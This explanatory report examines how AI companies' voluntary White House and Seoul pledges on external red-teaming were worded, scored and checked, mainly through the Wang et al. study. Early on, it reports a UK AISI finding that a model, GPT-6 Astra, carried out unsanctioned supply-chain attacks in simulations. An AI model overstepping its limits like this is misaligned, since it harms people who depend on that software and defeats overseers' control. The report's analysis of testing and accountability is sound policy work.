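# Measuring whether AI companies kept their pledges to have frontier models tested externally

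## What the companies promised about external testing

In 2023 and 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI systems promised several governments that outsiders would help test those systems for dangerous abilities. Sixteen companies made the White House commitments to the United States government between July 2023 and July 2024. Sixteen companies, many of them the same, made the Seoul commitments in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea hosted. Both sets of commitments were voluntary. No government set up a way to check whether the companies kept their promises, so academics, nonprofit groups and journalists have tried to measure this themselves. Their results differ widely, and much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the promises.

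### What external testing involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. In external testing, people who do not work for the model's developer examine it for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) distinguished two methods. Model evaluations, such as benchmarks, produce numbers that another team can easily reproduce. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries, looking for ways to misuse the model or break its defences. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a testing body that the British government founded in November 2023, uses both. It asks a model hundreds of automated questions to gauge its abilities quickly, then has experts in a particular threat work through detailed scenarios with it. In September 2026, for example, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried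 out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software on which other software depends) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

What external testers can learn about a model depends on the access its developer gives them. If they can use only the finished product, and it refuses to help with a pathogen, they learn that the safeguard worked once but very little about what the model could do if someone bypassed it. The UK government therefore suggested giving external testers enough time, a version of the model without its safety mitigations, the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on data they choose), and the freedom to discuss their results. It also recognised that putting a copy of a model on a tester's own hardware creates another copy that someone could steal. The government said it was not mandating any of its suggestions. Neither set of commitments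 covers how long external testers should have with a model or how deeply they may examine it.

The main reason for wanting outside testers was developers' incentives. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, complained that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and that they were competing to build the best models quickest. He concluded that "we should not rely on them marking their own homework" (*UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*). The White House had taken a similar position that May. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) called testing independent of both government and developers an important part of evaluating models. It also announced that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others would let thousands of people probe their systems at DEF CON, a hacker convention.

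That exercise dealt with existing systems. Pre-deployment testing finishes before the public gets the model, so it can still change the decision to release it. Some releases are irreversible, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work. The UK government therefore thought external evaluation was particularly important before deployment.

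### The White House commitments

The American pledge consists of eight commitments, and external testing belongs to the first. Its headline binds companies to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas that include misuse, societal risks and national security. The paragraph underneath, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is more demanding. There the companies commit to developing a detailed red-teaming regime, which includes "drawing on independent domain experts", and they commit to it "for all major public releases of new models within scope". They also undertake to give significant attention to five kinds of risk:

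- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons;
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities;
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, up to the control of physical equipment;
- a model's capacity to copy itself;
- societal harms such as bias and discrimination.

This is fairly detailed for a voluntary pledge, but it says little about the outsiders. A "domain expert" might be a biologist whom the company hires for a week or an organisation with its own test suite and the right to publish. The text also doesn't define "major". Oddly, the first commitment does not contain the word "before". That timing comes from the publicity. The White House's fact sheet for the second round, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes testing of AI systems "before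 their release", with independent experts doing part of it. The sixth commitment, on public reporting, only implies the same timing when it mentions adversarial testing to judge a model's "fitness for deployment".

Soon after the first announcement, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments don't specify whether external experts will get the version about to go on sale or an earlier one that may change with further training. The commitments also don't specify what part the experts' findings will play in the decision to release. A company whose outside red-teamers saw only an early version can therefore argue that it kept the first commitment as written, while a critic can answer that nobody outside the company tested the product.

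The fourth commitment also involves outsiders. It concerns bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay people who find and report flaws. The commitment covers weaknesses that remain after red-teaming, so a bounty is a poor substitute for the testing in the first commitment.

These promises apply only to models "within scope", and the White House changed the scope between the first and second rounds of signatures. In July 2023 it covered generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 given as examples of released models that a new one would have to surpass. Read literally, this exempts every company except the leader. A developer in third place could release a much stronger model, move up to second and owe no external testing for it. "Current" is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, almost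 every large model of the following years is within scope, because GPT-4 was soon no longer hard to beat. If it means the time of each model's release, which seems the more natural reading, the scope includes only models more powerful than any already released.

The second-round text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, replaced the industry-wide threshold with a company-specific one, covering models that surpass "the current most advanced model produced by the company". A developer that trails the industry leaders is therefore covered when its new model beats its own previous best. Smaller, cheaper versions of a flagship are not covered, nor are specialised models that are very good at biology, say, but weaker overall than their maker's best. Because the text says "produced", a company with a stronger model in house could also release a weaker one and call it out of scope.

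The September text is also looser. Companies now red-team in ways consistent with their "contractual obligations", and attend to the listed risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". An opening sentence recognises that companies' responsibilities vary with their role in developing AI. These additions make sense for a group that included Palantir and Salesforce alongside developers of large models, though each gives a signatory another reason to say that a particular test was not its responsibility. It is unclear from the September text whether the first seven signatories moved to the new scope. Apple joined ten months later, and the White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), contains no scope clause.

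### The Seoul commitments

In the Seoul text, each company mainly promises to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. This framework is a policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), mentions external testing in three places.

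In the preamble, the companies affirm their commitment to "current best practices", the first of which is internal and external red-teaming "for severe and novel threats". This is the document's plainest promise of external testing, and it is not qualified by "as appropriate". However, it doesn't mention independent experts or particular releases, and it omits the American list of risks.

In Paragraph I, companies firmly commit to assessing the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, saying they "will" do so. Their assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", which could come from third-party evaluators (organisations outside the developer that test its models) or home governments. This is weaker than a duty to obtain external results, because a company that commissions no external evaluation has none to consider and can say that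 it judged none appropriate.

Under paragraph VIII, companies explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the risks of their models. Because of the words "if at all", this is only a promise to disclose, and a company that said it involved nobody would have kept it. Paragraph VII adds a general duty of public transparency, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Companies should then share more detailed information with "trusted actors", including their home governments, as appropriate. It is unclear how much this requires, and *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) is devoted to the question.

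The Seoul commitments define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A new model therefore qualifies if it only equals the most advanced models, whereas the July 2023 wording required it to surpass them. New releases fall under the three definitions roughly as follows, if "current" means current at the time of release.

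| New model | White House, July 2023 | White House, September 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger than every released model | In scope | In scope, unless its maker has a stronger one in house | In scope |
| Level with the best rival, and its maker's best so far | Out | In scope | In scope |
| Its maker's best so far, but behind the leaders | Out | In scope | Out |
| Cheaper and weaker version of its maker's best | Out | Out | Out, unless it still matches the leaders |

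The two lists of signatories overlap but are not identical. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the three rounds of signatories to the White House commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first sixteen Seoul signatories, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the four that joined just before the French summit.

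| Pledge | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| White House | 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| White House | 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| White House | 26 July 2024 | Apple |
| Seoul | 21 May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu |
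| Seoul | 7 February 2025 | 01.ai, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

Ten companies made both the American and Seoul pledges. Apple made only the American one, and xAI and Mistral made only the Seoul one, so anyone scoring all of these companies has to specify which pledge each score refers to.

### What neither text supplies

Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text defines when a company has fulfilled its pledge. Wang and colleagues, who scored companies against the White House text in 2025, found that it offers no "decidable criteria" for telling whether a company has done enough, and had to write their own. Neither text specifies how many outsiders must test a model, for how long, for which risks, or with what right to object, so an afternoon with one contractor and a two-month study by a government institute both count as external red-teaming.

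There is some excuse for the vagueness about what the tests should involve. The White House text calls model evaluation "an open area of scientific inquiry", and a precise protocol written in 2023 might well have locked in a bad method. But a company can still state who tested a model and on what dates, because that doesn't depend on the state of the science.

Neither the American nor the Seoul commitments require companies to state what external testing each model received. The American signatories promised to disclose their "red-teaming and safety procedures" and to publish, for each significant new model in scope, the safety evaluations they had conducted and the results of adversarial testing. A company could meet these terms with a report that didn't separate internal from external results. The Seoul signatories promised to explain how outsiders are involved in general, but not to do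 so for each model.

No one had the job of checking whether the companies kept their pledges. On the day of the first announcement, the Associated Press reported that the pledges called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable (carried by Fortune as *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow...*, 2023). Wang and colleagues found no monitoring mechanism two years later. UK AISI is the closest to one, and at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, countries and companies agreed that governments have a role in seeing that external safety testing occurs, according to the UK government (2023). But the institute's remit, in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is to test models and research safety, not to record who has kept a pledge. It also needed the companies' cooperation. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*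 cited a Politico report of April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-deployment testing had yet to give the institute access. When the magazine asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

Neither pledge includes a penalty for companies that break it. The White House described its commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul text in a UK government press release but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

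### The choices left to scorers

Anyone measuring whether a company did what its pledge required has to supply what the governments left out, starting with which sentence to judge the company against. A company that openly admits to using no external testers passes under paragraph VIII of the Seoul text but fails under its preamble. One that brings in outsiders only after launch may pass under the first White House commitment but fail under the fact sheet.

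The scorer then has to choose which models to count. Scoring a company only on its flagship model favours the company, because flagships are the most likely to be tested externally. Scoring it on every release penalises it for models that the scope clauses arguably exclude. Under either rule, updates are hard to score because neither pledge specifies when an updated model counts as a new one. UK AISI has argued for testing again after significant changes to a released system, such as adding web search, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or a fine-tuning service.

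At the end of 2024, OpenAI had been under the White House commitments for seventeen months and Apple for five, so the same score would mean different things for the two companies. Anyone scoring them also has to decide, for each model, whether external testers had to finish before release or only start by then.

The hardest choice is how to score a company when evidence is missing, since the companies hold most of it. Scorers usually rely on the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. They can try to confirm these self-reported claims with the testers, but the testers may have signed confidentiality agreements, which the UK government itself recommended to protect market-sensitive data. If a system card doesn't mention outside testers, there may have been none, or there may have been some who aren't allowed to talk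 about it. A scorer who gives a zero is then partly measuring disclosure, while leaving the case out rewards the company for not disclosing.

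## Scoring public documents against the White House pledge

The most detailed attempt to check companies against the White House pledge comes from Wang and three colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They turned the pledge's eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no questions and answered each for all sixteen signatories, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% of the available points, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. The average was 53.3%. For red-teaming, the commitment that covers external testing, the average was 35%, and eight companies earned the point for external red-teaming. That count depends heavily on what the researchers accepted as evidence, and their notes would also support a count of four or eleven.

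### Turning the pledge into indicators

The thirty questions, called indicators, form a rubric that scorers use to award points. Wang and colleagues took the wording of every indicator from the White House text, to stay close to what the companies had signed. Each commitment has two to seven indicators, depending on how many separate promises it contains. The first has three: one for internal red-teaming, one for external red-teaming, and one for covering all five kinds of risk on the White House list.

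Each indicator is worth one point, with no half points. A company gets the point if the researchers found documents of its own showing that it had done what the excerpt describes. It gets zero if the documents were insufficient or there were none. The researchers acknowledge that a zero can therefore reflect a lack of disclosure. They thought it fair to judge the companies on public documents anyway, because the pledges were so prominent and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency.

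Yes-or-no scoring makes it easier for two people to agree, because they only have to decide whether a document describes an outside red team, not how many points out of ten that team deserves. But a company that hired outsiders once gets the same score as a company that has outsiders attack every model it releases. The researchers concede that binary indicators are "potentially reductive". They released all 480 scores with reasons and references, so anyone who prefers a different scale can build one.

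The researchers first collected each company's main documents, such as blog posts, technical reports, system cards, bug bounty pages and safety frameworks. For each company and indicator, they then ran a scripted search through Perplexity, an AI search service, asking what the company had done "since the beginning of 2023" that might fit the indicator. They checked the linked documents and added the relevant ones. They read hundreds of documents in all, but they warn that the collection is incomplete because companies take pages down or bury them deep in their websites.

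The scoring excluded leaks, journalism and analysis by outsiders for the sake of fairness, so that each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. This seems sensible for most of the thirty indicators but awkward for external testing, where somebody other than the company knows what happened. A third-party evaluator's own report on a model it had tested would be better evidence than the developer's summary, but the rule excludes it.

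Eight of the companies had published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments. The researchers relied on company documents for evidence but sometimes disagreed with the companies' conclusions. Meta, for instance, counted its public reports on its models as sharing information with other companies and governments, but the researchers gave points only for sharing information that wasn't already public.

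For indicators that concern a particular model, the researchers scored each company's flagship at the end of 2024, meaning the model they judged most prominent or most capable. For OpenAI this was o1, and for Anthropic the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the other choices are harder to defend. Google's flagship in the study is Gemini 1.0, although Google had released Gemini 1.5 early in 2024. Microsoft's is Phi-4, a small model. For Palantir and Scale AI, the researchers used products instead of models.

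Two of the four researchers then independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, each giving a source and a quotation for every score. When they disagreed, all four discussed the case and settled on a final score. The team wrote the detailed criteria for each indicator during scoring, in response to these disagreements.

### The red-teaming scores

On the three red-teaming indicators, the companies scored as follows.

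| Company | Model or system | Internal | External | All listed risks | Overall score, all commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Firefly Image 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37% |
| Amazon | Nova | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Apple | Apple Intelligence models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13% |
| Cohere | Command R+ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 43% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 77% |
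| IBM | Granite 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53% |
| Inflection | Inflection 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37% |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 73% |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| OpenAI | o1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| Palantir | AIP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47% |
| Salesforce | XGen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Scale AI | Donovan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 37% |
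| **All companies** | | **7 of 16** | **8 of 16** | **2 of 16** | **53%** |

Together the companies earned 17 of the 48 red-teaming points, or 35%. Of the eight commitments, only those on protecting model weights (23%) and bug bounties (34%) scored lower. The overall average was 53%, but this was raised by the watermarking commitment, on which companies scored 92%, in many cases because they make no audio or images and the researchers awarded the points by default. Without the four watermarking indicators, the average falls to 47%, which is closer to the red-teaming score.

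The overall score is a poor guide to external testing. External red-teaming is worth one point out of thirty, or 3.3 percentage points of a company's total. Publishing lists of what a model is and isn't suitable for is worth two points. Microsoft scores 73% without the external red-teaming point, while Stability AI scores 37% with it. The six highest-scoring companies were all early signatories that had joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, but two of them, Amazon and Microsoft, have no point for external red-teaming.

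More companies passed on external red-teaming than on internal because the internal criteria are stricter. For the internal point, a company has to show that its own red-teaming covered at least misuse, societal risks and national security. The external point has no such minimum. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI earned only the external point, though they probably red-team their own models too. Salesforce reported nineteen internal exercises but scored zero on the internal point because nothing in its account showed that they covered those three areas. Stability AI missed the internal point because the model card for Stable Diffusion describes red-teaming without distinguishing staff from outsiders.

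Few companies published what their external testers found. Under the commitment on public reporting, a separate indicator covers whether a company published results of adversarial testing. Of the eight companies with a point for external testing, only Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI also earned a point for publishing results. The researchers noted that Google's technical report on Gemini mentioned three types of external testing but gave no results for any of them. OpenAI's case is the clearest of the sixteen because its system card for o1 both described external red-teaming across all the listed risks and reported results from it.

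The study's best evidence of pre-deployment testing by outsiders comes from agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed to give the US AI Safety Institute, the American counterpart of UK AISI, access to their new models before and after release. The researchers counted these agreements under the second commitment, as sharing information with government, rather than under red-teaming, and only these two companies earned that point. This classification follows the White House text reasonably well, but a reader who looks only at the red-teaming rows won't find out which companies let a government body test their models before release.

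### What counts as external red-teaming

To earn the external point, a company has to disclose a structured, organised exercise devoted solely to external red-teaming. It must describe the outside team's role and activities separately from the work of its own staff. Bug bounties do not count, and because they have two indicators of their own under the fourth commitment, excluding them here also prevents a company from earning credit twice for the same programme.

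This criterion is stricter than the White House text in one way, because the first commitment doesn't oblige companies to describe their outside testers. It is laxer in others. A company can meet it with one adequately described exercise at any time since the start of 2023, whereas the commitment calls for red-teaming for every major release. Meeting it also doesn't depend on whether the outsiders finished before the release, which version of the model they had, or even whether they tested the flagship.

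Adobe works with outside security researchers, partly through a bounty that covers its image generator, Firefly. Wang and colleagues decided that this was not an organised external red-teaming effort and gave Adobe zero, though they credited the bounty under the fourth commitment. Microsoft failed because its 2024 transparency report described building capacity for external red-teaming but left unclear whether outsiders had red-teamed its models.

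Anthropic comfortably met this criterion. It had published an account of its work with outside biosecurity experts, who red-teamed its systems, and had taken part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, the public event at DEF CON in August 2023. The biosecurity account also dates from 2023, but the version of Claude named in the study came out in October 2024. Anthropic therefore earned the point for having had an external red-teaming programme, and the criterion doesn't cover whether outsiders tested that version of Claude.

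The convention event is a much weaker basis for a point, and for four companies (Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI) it is the only evidence listed. The researchers had some reason to accept it, since it was an organised exercise in which outsiders attacked the models. But it took place in August 2023, and these four companies didn't sign the pledge until September. The models on which the study scores Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI all came out in 2024, so nobody could have tested them at the event. The researchers' notes don't indicate that anyone attacked Donovan, Scale AI's system for military planning. They do mention that Scale AI red-teams other developers' models, but that is different from letting outsiders test its own.

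It is also doubtful that a crowd at a hacker convention counts as the "independent domain experts" named in the pledge. The source for these four points is a page by Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped organise the event, but under the study's own rule, only documents from the companies should count.

IBM and Salesforce received no points. IBM had an outside firm red-team its Granite models, and Salesforce reported two external red-teaming exercises, but the researchers rejected both because the companies had given too little information about how the exercises worked. This applies the criterion fairly, but the resulting ranking is strange given the four points awarded for the convention. On the evidence in the study, IBM came closer than Cohere to what the pledge describes, since it had outsiders red-team the family of models it was selling at the time.

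### Amazon's missing point

Amazon's zero for external red-teaming looks like a mistake. The researchers' stated reason is "No relevant evidence found." But further down the same table, they explain that Amazon gets no point for publishing the results of adversarial testing because it reports using both internal and external red-teaming but not what the testing found. Their source is Amazon's technical report on the Nova models, the models they were scoring the company on.

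In its technical report, *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), Amazon says that it works with a variety of third parties to red-team its models, in accordance with its commitment to the White House. It uses specialised outside firms for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. One partner, Nemesys Insights, runs red-teaming exercises and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people to do something dangerous. Amazon adds that it changed the models during development in response to its partners' feedback, which suggests that at least some of this work happened before release.

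That text comes from a copy dated June 2025. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 version whose wording may have differed, but their own note shows that it mentioned external red-teaming. They could have rejected the passage as too thin, as they did with IBM's, which would have been a judgement about the quality of the evidence. Instead, they reported finding none, which is an error of fact. Giving Amazon the point would raise its total from 20 to 21 out of 30, or 70%, and the number of companies credited with external red-teaming from eight to nine.

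How easily the count changes matters more than Amazon's own score. If a scorer asks only whether a company has publicly stated that outsiders red-teamed its models or has taken part in an event where they did, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce join the original eight, and eleven of sixteen pass. If the scorer instead excludes the convention, Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI drop out, leaving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Google's pass is less certain, because the study describes the other external red-teaming it relied on as "unstructured", while the criterion calls for a structured exercise. Both counts use the same documents and companies, so a headline such as "half of the signatories use external red-teamers" depends at least as much on the scorer's definition as on the companies' conduct.

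Amazon has since disclosed more about a later model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) includes a statement by METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI models. METR believed that the model did not cross Amazon's threshold for automating AI research and development. It based this mainly on results that Amazon supplied, namely benchmark scores and transcripts of the model's attempts at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Amazon also gave METR information to help it rule out that poor testing had hidden much of the model's ability.

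This statement is more informative than anything the study cites for Cohere or Nvidia, because it names the outside organisation, the question it examined and the evidence it used. But METR was checking Amazon's tests, and its statement doesn't describe any attempt of its own to make the model misbehave. Anyone scoring Amazon's 2026 documents with the 2025 rubric would have to decide whether a review of somebody else's results counts as red-teaming, which it probably doesn't under the criterion's wording.

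### Uneven standards for risk coverage

The third red-teaming indicator requires a company's red-teaming to have covered every risk on the White House list. Amazon described repeated rounds of red-teaming for safety, security, privacy, veracity and fairness, but it failed because the researchers found no evidence of tests for self-replication or for the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems. Meta failed because of the same two gaps. Google failed only because of the gap on tools and system interaction, and Microsoft failed because of gaps on autonomy and self-replication.

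Anthropic earned the point for describing red-teaming in "national security, CBRN [chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks], trust and safety", according to the recorded justification. This description includes neither self-replication nor tool use, the two gaps for which Amazon lost the point. By the standard the scorers applied to Amazon, this description alone would not have earned Anthropic the point.

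Other entries in Anthropic's table partly strengthen its case. The researchers note in the entry on safety evaluations that Anthropic had published results on autonomous replication and cybersecurity in its addendum on Claude 3.5, and they mention tests for discrimination and stereotype bias in the entry on societal risks. If one counts evaluations as well as red-teaming, Anthropic's published work covers four of the five listed risks, all except tool use. Google lost the point for omitting tool use alone.

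The researchers also judged Amazon partly on the wrong documents. Their entry on its risk coverage cites a service card, Amazon's equivalent of a system card, for Titan Text Premier, which is a different model from Nova. The entry also leaves out the specialist red-teaming for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks described in Nova's technical report. Including it would probably not have changed Amazon's score, because the indicator requires coverage of all five risks. But the comparison between the two companies is uneven, because the researchers filled in gaps when reading Anthropic's documents but missed relevant material in Amazon's.

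Applying the same standard to every company would change the result. If every listed risk needs explicit evidence of red-teaming, OpenAI may be the only company that passes. If a broad description and some published evaluations are enough, Google also has a good claim to the point. Under either standard, very few of the sixteen signatories documented red-teaming for every risk on the list they had agreed to, and this finding is more reliable than any single company's score.

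### How reliable a single score is

Before any discussion, the two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 cells, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues describe as "substantial agreement". Raw agreement overstates consistency on yes-or-no questions, because two people answering by coin toss would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the scorers achieved. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

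To calculate kappa exactly, one needs the share of points that each scorer initially awarded, which the paper doesn't give. A reasonable assumption is that both awarded points at the final rate of 53.3%. By chance alone, both would then award a point in 28.4% of cells (0.533 × 0.533) and both would withhold it in 21.8% (0.467 × 0.467). Chance agreement is the sum of the two, 50.2%. The statistic is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

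kappa = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51

The scorers therefore achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The result hardly depends on the assumption, since kappa would be 0.49 if both had awarded points in 40% or in 60% of cells. On the scale researchers commonly use, a kappa of 0.51 is "moderate" agreement, and "substantial" agreement begins at 0.61.

The scorers disagreed about 117 cells, almost one in four. A rough estimate of their error rate assumes that every cell has a right answer and that each scorer misses it equally often and independently of the other. If *e* is the chance of a miss, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.756. This gives an *e* of about 0.14, so each scorer would have got about one cell in seven wrong. Both would be wrong in only 2% of cells, so the scores on which they initially agreed are fairly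 reliable.

The number of remaining errors depends on how often the four researchers' discussions settled the disputed cells correctly. If they always did, about 2% of the final scores are wrong. If they did so only half the time, about 14% are wrong. Among the sixteen scores for external red-teaming, that would mean between zero and two errors.

The model probably underestimates scoring errors, because scorers don't err independently. Both scorers read the same vague sentence from the White House and largely the same company documents, so they could misread it in the same way or overlook the same page. Red-teaming may also be harder to score than the average indicator. The 75.6% agreement rate covers all thirty indicators, including some that left little to dispute, such as whether a company reports what its model can do, which all sixteen do. The paper doesn't give a separate rate for red-teaming.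 However, the criteria improved during scoring, so two new scorers using the finished rubric might agree more often than the first two did.

With errors of this size, a difference of one or two points between companies means very little. Amazon and Meta, both at 20 points, could easily change places with Microsoft at 22. The gap between OpenAI's 25 points and Apple's 4 is much too large for scoring errors to explain. Each company's result on the external red-teaming indicator is a single cell, so one error can make it wrong. A zero there is best treated as a reason to check the evidence, which the researchers have made easy to look up.

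### Differences between the versions

The average score differs between versions of the study. Wang and colleagues posted it as a preprint on 11 August 2025 and revised it on 24 September. An abridged version appeared in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society on 15 October. The average in the abstract is 53% on the preprint's listing page, 54% in the published paper, and 52% on both the conference's own page for the paper and the study's listing at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In the body of the text, the average is 52.3% in the preprint and 53.3% in the published paper.

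The preprint's table of all 480 individual scores settles the question, since the companies' points add up to 256, or 53.3%. The company scores given above come from that table. The preprint's running text has older figures that put Anthropic and Microsoft level with OpenAI at 83.3%, but the table gives Anthropic 80% and Microsoft 73.3%. The published paper has the same scores as the table for both companies.

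Some discrepancies remain in the published paper. Palantir scores 36.7% in the paper's text and 47% in the preprint's table. The difference is the three points for protecting model weights, which the researchers awarded by default because, to their knowledge, Palantir doesn't develop frontier models. Those points also explain why the average for that commitment is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body. Scale AI scores 36.7% in the text and 40% in the table, because its score in the table includes a point for sharing information with other companies, which it doesn't get in the preprint's appendix.

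The published paper omits the appendices, which contain the scoring criteria and the evidence for each company. To see why a company did or didn't get the point for external red-teaming, readers need the preprint or the data the researchers released.

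## Questionnaires to companies and grades from expert panels

Wang and colleagues relied on what companies had published. Other assessors have questioned the companies directly, which can reveal facts that no system card contains but also gives each company another chance to describe itself favourably. A journalist at MIT Technology Review questioned them in July 2024, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has collected reports from AI developers since 2025. The most elaborate effort is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute surveys the companies, compiles evidence and has a panel of experts give grades. In the July 2026 edition, four of nine companies had named outside organisations that tested their flagship model before release. No company got more than a C+ for risk assessment,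 but that grade covers much besides external testing.

### What companies told journalists

A year after the first seven companies made the White House commitments, Melissa Heikkilä asked all of them what they had done since. She reported the answers in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). Inflection declined to comment. The other six said that both their own staff and outsiders red-teamed their models. Anthropic and OpenAI added that outside experts did so before new models launched. In Anthropic's case, UK AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

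Wang and colleagues later gave only four of these six companies the point for external red-teaming. To satisfy the magazine, a company just had to say that it used outside red-teamers. It didn't have to show which models they had tested or when they had finished, so a "yes" could mean a programme for every release or one exercise the year before.

MLex made a similar inquiry around the end of 2024 and got much the same response. Every first-round signatory except Inflection gave details, and they all said they tested their models both internally and externally. These answers add little to the earlier ones, because both times the companies were reporting on their own testing.

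Merve Hickok, an expert on AI and democracy, commented on the first inquiry. She saw some good practices in how companies treated their own products, but found the companies "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and protecting rights, the University of Michigan School of Information reported in *Hickok*. She wanted regulation instead of voluntary commitments.

### Reports to the G7

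The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, begun in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G7 then asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring whether organisations adopted the code. But the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, launched in February 2025, is a questionnaire in which organisations describe their own practices.

The OECD published the first reports in April 2025. That September, its *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed submissions from twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce (OECD, 2025). All five had also made the White House commitments.

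The analysis offers little evidence about external testing. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of its ten main findings, notes that many participants report adversarial testing such as red-teaming. None of the ten findings covers whether the red-teamers came from outside the company, how long they had or what they found. The most relevant remark is that companies commonly engage with governments and academics, which could mean anything from testing models together to attending a conference.

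The reports are also hard to compare. The framework defines advanced AI so broadly that participants ranged from frontier developers to small teams adapting other people's models. Participants asked for more structured answers, which would help, but they strongly objected to anyone ranking the reports, arguing that this could penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part. The concern about honesty is reasonable, since a company that admits to a weakness would rank below one that keeps quiet about it. But without comparing the companies in some way, nobody can use the reports to judge which ones kept their promises.

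The AI Safety Index avoids the problem by counting only whether a company has submitted a Hiroshima report. Submission is one of its ten indicators for information sharing, so a report can improve a company's grade there even if it contains nothing about outside testers.

### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* came out in December 2024. Seven experts assessed six companies on 42 indicators. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a D+ and xAI a D-, according to the United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*. The experts called for third parties to validate every company's risk assessments.

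New editions followed in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The latest, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies and 37 indicators. The institute chose the companies mainly for the capability of their models rather than for their pledges. Seven had made at least one of the two pledges, including the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had made neither, so a poor grade for either company reflects its safety practices, not a broken pledge.

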